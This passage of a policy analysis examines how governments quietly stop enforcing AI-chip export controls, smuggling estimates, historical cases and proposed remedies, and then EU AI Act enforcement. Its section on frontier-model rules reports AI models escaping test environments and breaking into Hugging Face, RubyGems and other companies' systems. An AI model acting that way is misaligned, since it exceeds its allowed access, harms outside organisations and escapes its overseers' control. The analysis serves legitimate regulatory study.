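| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

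Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted the doubtful ones and scaled up the rest to account for undetected smuggling, reaching a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales and reached 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates and gives the first more weight.

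Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, about 50,000 chips that are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

Estimates of total smuggling depend even more on the assumed detection rate. Influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumes that authorities and reporters have found about a quarter of all diverted chips. Its text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but one of its notes gives 10 to 60. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 10 per cent would imply a million in total, while 80 per cent would imply only 125,000.

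Assuming a fixed detection rate is a particular problem for anyone trying to detect dropped enforcement. When an agency stops looking, it finds fewer cases, so an estimate that scales up detected cases at a fixed rate will fall just as smuggling becomes safer. Dealers in China keep selling regardless of what American agents do, so the estimate from the Chinese side is a better guide during a lapse. Outsiders should suspect weaker enforcement if detected cases fall while dealers get busier.

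A rise in smuggling does not by itself show that a government has stopped enforcing a rule. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling for 2025 is three times its figure for 2024, partly because the United States tightened a rule. After BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China within three months, according to a Financial Times investigation described in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The documented minimum is far lower than any of the modelled estimates. C4ADS traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, and says its count almost certainly understates the total.

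### What exposed the known cases

Governments that quietly stopped applying a control have been exposed mostly by insiders, courts and people with a legal right to see the documents, rather than by counting.

| What was hidden or unclear | Began | What exposed it | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in CoCom exceptions | Late 1960s | A 1977 law requiring a report to Congress | Up to eleven years |
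| Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union | 1981 | A former salesman's letter, then American officials and the press | Nearly six years |
| MITI's acceptance of the company's denial | Early 1986 | American officials, the press and a police raid | About a year |
| Britain's looser guideline for Iraq | December 1988 | Documents and testimony at a criminal trial | Nearly four years, and seven for the full account |
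| American officials' belief that Pakistan's government protected smugglers | December 1987 | Declassified papers | About 26 years |
| Justice Department promises to TikTok's distributors | Early 2025 | A Freedom of Information Act request | About five months |
| Whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad needed licences for top chips | May 2025 | Commerce's own guidance to exporters | Just over a year |
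| The pause in Commerce's Megaspeed inquiry | Later in 2025 | Unnamed officials and the press | About a year |
| Blackwell servers in Shanghai | Late 2025 | Chinese documents and the maker's serial numbers | About a year |

The table makes these detection methods look more effective than they are, because it omits reversals that nobody has exposed. The shorter detection times for recent cases may also mislead, since secret reversals from 2025 that take longer to expose are not in the table yet.

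An outcome may have helped reveal the Toshiba case. According to one account cited by King's College London, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined that with other evidence.

Whistleblowers can describe unwritten instructions, but they may have grievances and usually know only their own part of the work. The Toshiba salesman had a grievance, but his report was correct. CNAS wants Congress to pay people who report export violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. The commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011, at 10 to 30 per cent of each penalty. CNAS also suggests letting private citizens sue violators for a share of the fine. Such a suit could bring a case before a judge even if BIS had ignored it, although the Justice Department can ask the court to dismiss similar suits under the existing law on false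 claims.

Court disclosure reveals the most when one part of a government prosecutes what another part allowed, as in Britain in 1992. It is rare because most defendants plead guilty or settle. Even then, indictments give dates, quantities and routes, and much of what outsiders know about chip smuggling comes from them.

The TikTok letters became public through records requests because the Justice Department had no special secrecy law to rely on. ECRA, by contrast, shields licence applications and evidence from investigations, so a request for a named company's file will probably fail. Requests for monthly counts, instructions to staff or rules on who must approve a case have a better chance.

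Auditors can get information that requesters cannot, but someone has to ask them the right question. GAO learned of the removed licence conditions while reviewing BIS's staffing and information sharing for a senator. GAO's findings appeared months after the period it studied. The inspector general published the China audit with redactions.

**Company filings** can reveal a new restriction quickly, because listed firms must warn investors of serious losses. In April 2025 Nvidia said it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion after the United States restricted exports of its H20 chip. Filings are worse at revealing a lapsed restriction. A company that profits from weak enforcement has no reason to report it, and private companies such as Megaspeed do not file. Listed suppliers sometimes disclose a subpoena, and a researcher can check whether later filings mention it again.

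**Foreign authorities** can act without waiting for Washington, but they have their own interests. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 in a case involving servers worth $390 million, and Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips the same year. On 13 November 2026 Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States to curb smuggling, while bankers reported that about half of the financing for its planned data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia was trying to avoid new American licence requirements, which BIS imposed six days later, so its seizures may partly have been for show.

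A foreign government also knows which of its requests Washington left unanswered. Singapore has already complained about the help it received over Megaspeed. If its officials kept a dated list of every request to BIS, with the product and company concerned, they could see whether BIS had become slower to answer on all products or only on chips, and they could publish the comparison without revealing American secrets.

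## How compute rules could be made to last

Outsiders usually take a year or more to notice that a government has stopped enforcing a control, and by then the goods have already gone. Compute rules would last longer if it were harder for governments to quietly stop enforcing them, or if lapses in enforcement ended sooner.

### The argument that compute rules will lapse

The pessimistic case has four premises. Companies obey a control only as far as they expect punishment for breaking it. A government can stop punishing violations more easily than it can change the text. The public is less likely to notice this than a repeal. And the companies that gain from weak enforcement are few and well organised, while the harm is spread thinly across the whole population. If all four are true, officials who find a rule inconvenient will tend to leave the text in place without enforcing it, and nobody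 with much influence will stop them.

Some firms obey rules that nobody is enforcing, or do more than the law requires, because they expect enforcement later. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for more than three weeks after President Trump suspended the law against it, and they had reason to fear a later Attorney General. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes Nvidia going beyond its legal duties. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia told "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, that those outside the United States must install its tracking software. It did so in the middle of a scandal, with Congress about to legislate. The front companies and resellers in the smuggling cases have much less to lose, and some may no longer exist when a new administration arrives.

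A government that can easily stop enforcing a rule may also be able to resume easily. CoCom's members ended a decade of leniency soon after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Japan more than doubled its export-control staff after the Toshiba scandal. Both recoveries followed a shock, however, and neither got back what exporters had already sold. How much easier it is to ignore a rule than to repeal it also depends on who wrote it. BIS can rescind its own regulations almost as fast as it can issue a press release, so it gains little by leaving them unenforced. A President who dislikes an act of Congress gains much more, because he can't repeal it himself. Making a rule's text harder to change can therefore increase the temptation to ignore it, as the National Academies warned about CoCom's unanimity rule.

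Leaks and congressional pressure have ended the silence in several cases, which counts against the third premise. Members of Congress also look for lapses. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House pressed for enforcement of a Biden-era rule on how carefully chipmakers check their customers. But exposure can depend on events that have little to do with the rule. Epoch AI published its estimate of smuggling into China in April 2026, but Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December, after he had resigned for eleven days over an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive with suspected ties to Chinese intelligence. According to Hendrix, Senator Warren told the hearing that the main questions were about Nvidia's profits and "why our government let him do that", rather than the affair.

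Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 fits the fourth premise. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before exporters could sell them to China. Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from that year's defence bill. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Even with its best chips barred, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. The spending Banks cites equals about 0.2 per cent of that quarter's sales there.

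Rival agencies can push for enforcement. The Treasury reportedly wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List while Commerce delayed, and British customs officers prosecuted exporters whom other departments had tolerated. These agencies have staff, files and a professional interest in the rule, so those who lose from lax enforcement are better organised than the premise suggests. But the agencies lose their influence when the President takes a side. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told senators Trump had phoned him twice during his absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. As far as is known, neither call concerned enforcement, but an agent working on an Nvidia case would have noticed them.

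The four premises hold best in quiet periods, and a scandal or a war can reverse them all at once. This suggests that compute rules are more likely to lapse for a time than to end permanently. Suppose a government that enforces a rule has a 10 per cent chance each year of quietly stopping, and that lapses last three years on average. It would enforce the rule for about ten years in every thirteen, or 77 per cent of the time. Halving either the chance of a lapse or the length of each lapse would raise the share to 87 per cent, so prevention and early exposure are equally valuable in this invented example. Early exposure has another advantage, because prosecutors can still punish sales made during a short lapse.

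### Duties and time limits

Congress could turn some of BIS's powers into duties. ECRA permits enforcement, but a stricter law could require BIS to open a case within 60 days of any credible report that someone has diverted powerful AI chips. An official who ignored such a report would be breaking the law, and an auditor could compare the number of reports with the number of cases.

American experience suggests that a duty needs a deadline and someone able to insist on it. The "shall arrest" statutes did not help Texas in 2023 because the Supreme Court held that the state could not sue to enforce them. A 2017 sanctions law is a closer parallel. It required the President to penalise anyone he determined had made a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry, but set no deadline for that finding. Turkey began receiving Russian air-defence missiles in July 2019, but Trump imposed no sanctions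 under the law until 14 December 2020, three days after Congress had passed a defence bill ordering him to do so within 30 days of its enactment. Other considerations may have influenced the timing, but the deadline seems to have prompted him to act when the open-ended duty had not.

A duty to act on reports also leaves agents less choice about which cases to pursue. With about 300 enforcement positions, BIS could spend its time on weak reports, some from competitors, while a serious smuggler went free. A duty limited to a few products, such as AI chips above a set performance level, would take less of agents' time.

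Lengthening the time limit for penalties would need no extra agents. In 2024 Congress raised the limit from five years to ten for violations of the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions, but kept it at five under ECRA. Ten years is longer than two presidential terms, so a seller could not count on one friendly President staying in office until the limit expired. Companies would have to keep records longer and defend themselves over older events. Norway proposed a ten-year limit after the Kongsberg affair.

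### Reports and licence reviews

BIS already has to send Congress an annual report, but in July 2026 Warren was still asking for the 2024 report. A better rule would require the inspector general or GAO to count the diversion reports BIS received, the cases it opened, and the cases it closed without action, and to publish the counts by product on a fixed date. If BIS received 200 reports about chips and opened no cases, Congress would know within a year. BIS could delay the figures by some months so that smugglers could not use them to judge their current chances of being caught.

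Congress could also require officials to report a general decision not to enforce. A 2002 federal law requires the Attorney General to tell Congress within 30 days about a policy of not enforcing a law or regulation. The duty also applies to other agencies, but in every case only if the reason for the policy is that the provision is unconstitutional. If the duty applied whatever the reason, it would have covered the non-enforcement announced in the Commerce press release of May 2025. An administration that wanted to conceal a lapse might ignore the duty, but the officials who drafted the order would then be breaking a law as well as a custom.

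Britain adopted something similar after the Scott Report. Its Export Control Act of 2002 replaced the 1939 emergency powers and requires ministers to lay their licensing guidance before Parliament and report every year. The published criteria also gave judges a standard for reviewing licensing decisions. In 2019 the Court of Appeal held that ministers had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia unlawfully, because they had not assessed whether Saudi forces had already broken the laws of war in Yemen. The ministers made that assessment, called the violations isolated, and resumed licensing in 2020, so the law forced them to explain their decision but did not change it.

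The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's successor to the GAIN AI Act, would give Congress 30 days to review and block licences for some advanced chips before sales go ahead, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has long had a similar right over large arms sales, but has never used it to stop a sale over a President's veto. In 2019 both houses voted against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. Even so, legislators learn who the buyer is and have time to object, and administrations sometimes change a sale to avoid a fight.

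Review of this kind applies only when BIS issues a licence, so an administration that lets exporters ship without one has nothing to notify. The 30 days would also lengthen a process that already averages two months.

### Enforcers outside the trade ministry

Officials who promote exports have a reason not to look for illegal ones, as MITI's handling of Toshiba Machine suggests. Congress could move BIS's agents from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department or Homeland Security, whose investigators already work on smuggling.

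Japan tried such a separation in nuclear safety. Until 2012 its nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power and was the successor to the ministry that had trusted Toshiba Machine. After the Fukushima accident the legislature created a regulator outside the ministry. It set stricter standards, and no Japanese reactor operated between September 2013 and August 2015. The comparison is loose, because the accident would have led to stricter rules anyway, but it shows both the benefit and the possible drawback of separation.

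Separation can also harm exporters. British customs officers were independent enough to expose the relaxation of controls on Iraq, but they did so by prosecuting men whose sales had ministers' approval. Agents in another department would also lose daily contact with the engineers who understand the control list. And because that department would still answer to the President, moving the agents would not protect against a White House decision such as the TikTok orders.

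Allied governments do not answer to the US President, so they could keep enforcing controls that the United States neglects. Singapore has charged people over diverted servers, Malaysia has seized shipments, and Taiwan put Huawei on its own control list in 2025. If two governments each had an independent 20 per cent chance of neglecting a control, both would neglect it only 4 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because much allied enforcement follows American pressure and would probably weaken if that pressure did.

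The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, is meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Its main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align, and الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) adds that American officials must negotiate with them before imposing controls on companies abroad. Negotiating first is sensible because allies have little reason to enforce a control they resent, as the dispute with Britain over the Soviet gas pipeline showed.

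### Rewards and private lawsuits

Smuggling needs insiders, and a large enough reward makes it hard for a firm to keep them quiet. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. If a firm made a $30 million profit on an illegal $50 million sale, the maximum fine would be $100 million and the reward could reach $30 million. The firm would have to give one employee its entire profit to match that. BIS usually settles for far less than the maximum, which would reduce the reward in proportion. If the firm paid 3 per cent of the sale value, as GlobalFoundries did, the fine would be $1.5 million and the reward at most $450,000.

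Informants also receive no reward if the agency does nothing, so rewards are a weak defence against deliberate non-enforcement. They would be a stronger one if the law also paid informants for cases that the Justice Department or an allied government brought.

Private lawsuits would allow enforcement when the agency does not act. Under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue in the government's name and keep a share of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that this share gives the person standing to sue, so a similar law for chip smuggling would avoid the standing problem that defeated Texas.

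The administration could still ask a court to dismiss a private enforcement suit, but it would have to do so publicly and give reasons. Such suits may also be unconstitutional. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that suits under the False Claims Act give private people a power that only properly appointed officials may hold, and the government appealed. Private suits could also expose intelligence sources, let competitors harass each other, or disrupt a negotiation, so they seem better suited to cases of deliberate smuggling than to disputes over how a product is classified.

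### Chips that report their location

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could help to prove where the chip is. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. A signal in fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would therefore rule out Shanghai and Shenzhen. A smuggler who relayed the messages to China and back would add time, which would make the chip look farther away. Someone who extracted the key could defeat the test, so the hardware has to protect the key.

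Slow routers and indirect cables make the estimate less precise. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The estimate also doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

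The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Seventeen days later the company announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

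Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when its requirement that these cloud companies track their chips will start. Smugglers who buy small batches through shell companies and resellers could escape the requirement because it applies to cloud companies. Nvidia adopted the requirement voluntarily and could drop it just as easily, and it would be checking its own customers.

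Location reports would make violations easier to find, so a shortage of agents would be a weaker excuse for inaction. About 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips are unaccounted for, and a working system could have shown which of them had moved or stopped responding. But officials could still ignore the reports, so to guard against a silent reversal, the reports should also go to an inspector general or a congressional auditor. Customers have fair objections. A foreign company may not want an American agency to know where its computers are, and a mechanism inside the chip might give hackers a way in.

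### The bills before Congress

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to put three chip bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. He was the last legislator whose consent the sponsors needed. Faisal wrote the next day that negotiators could release the final text within the week. Both houses must then pass it and the President must sign it.

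| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and let Congress review other licences | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location checks or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
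| MATCH Act | Restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment and its servicing | Agreed for the defence bill, with softer terms on servicing |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay informants a share of fines | Not one of the three agreed bills |
| Higher ECRA penalties | Raise the maximum civil fine to four times the value of a sale | Not one of the three agreed bills |

Senator Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing immediately complained that the chip measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the Nvidia scandal broke in November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that many Republicans had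 joined Democrats in calling for tighter controls. The measures therefore predate the scandal, which mainly improved their chances of passing.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump will "have to sign" the defence bill because it includes money he wants. Trump has also said more than once that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he may not object to the main provision. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. Scott's agreement probably raises that figure. According to الاقتصادية, the bills have passed the stage at which the White House usually presses for final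 changes.

Opponents want Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues that the bill should pass without additions and that Congress can protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. The procedural objection is reasonable, since a must-pass bill gives members little chance to vote on each control separately. But putting controls in such a bill also makes it harder for a single company to remove one, as Nvidia did in 2025.

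The bills would strengthen the text of the controls more than their enforcement. BIS could no longer allow Blackwell sales to China by rewriting a regulation, but the TikTok law was also an act of Congress, and the executive branch still declined to enforce it. No reported provision of the agreed bills would let anyone outside the executive branch act if Commerce did not enforce the controls.

The Chip Security Act leaves Commerce considerable choice. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism that reveals diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be a location signal or a periodic inspection. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that inspections need not be random or made at short notice, so the people inspected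 could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. According to Newsroom America, a company's own statement about its chips is another option. If Commerce wanted to spare exporters, it could choose the weakest of these and still comply with the law. Negotiators reportedly made only minor changes to the bills, but the final text may be stricter on this point.

### What would have changed the earlier cases

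| Case | Feature most likely to have helped | Feature that would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, 1986 | An enforcer outside MITI, able to send the salesman's letter straight to the police | A reward, since the salesman wrote without one |
| Britain's guideline for Iraq, 1988 to 1990 | A duty to lay the new wording before Parliament | A separate enforcer, since Customs already was one |
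| Aid to Pakistan, 1985 to 1989 | Access for congressional auditors to the intelligence behind each certification | A legal duty to certify, since the President already had one |
| TikTok law, 2025 | A named group of people with the right to sue | Writing the ban into a statute, which Congress had done |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 to 2026 | A requirement to publish any general non-enforcement order as a dated legal notice | Location reports, since the government had rejected the rule itself |
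| Headquarters gap, 2025 to 2026 | The same legal notice, because its drafters would have had to list the paragraphs it covered | Location reports, since chips at a subsidiary in Malaysia were where the papers said |
| Megaspeed, 2025 to 2026 | Location reports | A separate enforcer, since Justice took the case |
| Other chip cases that allegedly stalled, 2025 | Published counts of reports received and cases opened | Higher maximum fines |

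These are judgements about what officials would have done under other rules, and some are less certain than others. Police in Japan might have taken a letter from a disgruntled salesman no more seriously than MITI did. Congress might have accepted the certifications on Pakistan even after seeing the intelligence, because many members also wanted to arm the Afghan resistance. The two rows about the AI Diffusion Rule are the most certain, since BIS wrote exactly this kind of notice when it suspended the Affiliates Rule.

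The best remedy varies across the rows. Publication helps when the government is willing to admit what it is doing, or would be embarrassed by hiding it. If a President openly refuses to enforce a statute, only a court, or Congress acting against the President's wishes, can do much about it.

### Bargaining room and bad rules

Governments trade controls for concessions, as Washington did in 2025 with the Affiliates Rule and reportedly with Nvidia's H20 chip. The issue came up again when Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026 and Senate Democrats publicly pressed him over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A President who could not relax a control would have less to offer. Rules that make controls hard to relax could also keep a mistaken one in place. Chips improve so quickly that a threshold that catches the best processor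 today may catch an ordinary one in a few years, as probably happened with CoCom's limits on computers.

The objection is strongest against statutes that fix technical limits for a long time. The AI Overwatch Act partly avoids this problem with its 18-month minimum. If the President signs the bill in December 2026, the guaranteed ban would end around June 2028, before the next presidential election. Congress or the administration would then have to decide openly whether to keep it. A control with an end date may not last as long as one without, but officials have less reason to abandon it in secret.

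To bargain over a rule, a government must be able to suspend it, and a published stay lets it do so. BIS issued one for the Affiliates Rule within days of the trade deal, so China could see what it was getting. An unenforced rule is a poor bargaining chip, because the other side already has the benefit and may doubt that enforcement will return. Secrecy can help diplomacy, since a government may be able to make a useful concession privately that it could not defend at home, and a duty to publish would sometimes prevent this. British ministers had such a concession in mind in 1989, but it is hard to argue that Britain gained enough from the sales to Iraq to justify misleading Parliament.

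Congress could meet most of the objection by letting the executive change the substance of a control but restricting how it does so. BIS could still suspend or rescind a chip rule at once and for any lawful reason, provided it published the change, named the affected paragraphs and gave an end date for any suspension. Commerce could have met these requirements in May 2025 with a notice of a page or two.

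A duty to publish would still need a penalty, because an administration could ignore it. The law could stop the time limit for penalties from running while an unpublished policy of non-enforcement was in effect. Sellers who relied on an official's private assurance would then face prosecution for years after the policy ended, while those who relied on a published notice would be safe. The firms that gain most from leniency would therefore have a reason to press the government to announce it. However, a later government could punish some sellers who honestly believed what an official had told them. Judges could reduce this unfairness by considering good faith when they set penalties.

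## Frontier-model rules and the risk of non-enforcement

When a government stops enforcing a chip rule, outsiders can still find evidence in customs records, dealers' prices and the serial numbers on servers. They can find much less evidence when the rule covers frontier models. If a developer skips a required test or decides that an accident is too minor to report, nothing crosses a border, and the only record may be on the company's own computers.

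In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies after guessing credentials. The public heard about these accidents largely because the developers announced them. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

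Regulators of frontier models have some advantages over export-control agents. Only a few companies build these models, and they can't vanish like a front company in Malaysia. If an escaped model hacks a firm, that firm also has its own logs, but someone still has to decide to use that evidence.

| Rule | Who enforces it | What developers must publish or report | Who else can act | Maximum penalty |
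|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office | A public summary of training content; serious incidents, to the AI Office | Companies that build on a model can complain, and a scientific panel can raise an alert | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A public safety framework and a report on each new model; critical incidents, to the state's emergency office | Some employees can sue over retaliation | $1 million per violation |
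| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | A public safety framework; incidents, within 72 hours | Nobody outside government can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Nobody with a legal power to do so | Nothing that a law requires | Nobody | None |

### Who can make the Commission act

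The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself, with access to source code. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines for a company the size of Alphabet could exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes them directly, which avoids the delays that 27 national authorities have caused in enforcing European data-protection law.

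The Commission has no duty to use any of these powers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) provides only that the Commission "may" open a case. Once it has opened one, it can close the case only by formal decision, and if a complaint from a company that builds on the model prompted the case, it must first let that company comment. Neither safeguard applies if the Commission never opens a case.

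Few outsiders have a formal way to complain about a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a tool for the public to report AI systems that the AI Office supervises, another for developers' staff, and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. A business hacked by an escaped model could use the last channel only if it also built products on that developer's models. It could still write to the AI Office, but the procedural rules would not entitle it to an answer.

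The time limits favour enforcement more than those in the Toshiba and Kongsberg cases did. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, that period starts when the conduct ends. Any investigative step interrupts the period.

### What the Commission has done so far

By early September 2026, the Commission had used its new powers to send formal requests for information to selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some companies because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

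OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their accidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The change to formal requests matters because a developer that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main duties, which is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission also convened its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

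Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

This is not a slow start by the Commission's standards. EU duties for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, that December. The first fine, of €120 million, came two years later. If the AI cases moved at that pace, no developer would be fined until about the end of 2028, so the absence of fines before then would be weak evidence that the Commission was not enforcing the Act.

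### The research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic accidents both happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the accidents outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The Act's text gives this view some support, because its pre-release exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies may instead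 have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That theory concerns the developer's preparation, but it still depends on the duty applying before release.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. The Commission's strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, is also of little use against unreleased models. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a developer can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could require restrictions on models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems.

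If a court accepted the exemption, the public would know that the Act did not cover such accidents, and legislators could amend it. The Commission could instead quietly stop pursuing both cases after private assurances. Developers would then learn that it no longer applied its "entire lifecycle" reading, while the public would still have the spokesperson's statement that it did.

### An accident without a report

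Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

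Soares says the Act required the report. Euractiv is more cautious, because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, as OpenAI treated it, but that future incidents may not be. The incident had come to light only recently, so OpenAI may have been slow to notice it.

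The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in May, before its powers began. It could argue that the failure continued after 2 August, since no report had arrived by September. This would be a useful early case, because even a decision that the incident fell below the threshold would show other developers where the threshold was. Without a decision, each developer will interpret the threshold for itself.

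### The case for starting with cooperation

The European Commission calls its private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. They may volunteer less if they expect each disclosure to lead to a penalty, although the threat of a fine for incomplete answers gives them a reason to disclose more.

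The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports 145 staff in total, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows it. BIS had about 300 enforcement positions and still complained of a backlog, though it polices many more companies. In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) expected the office to start with problems common to all developers, which is ordinary prioritisation with so few staff.

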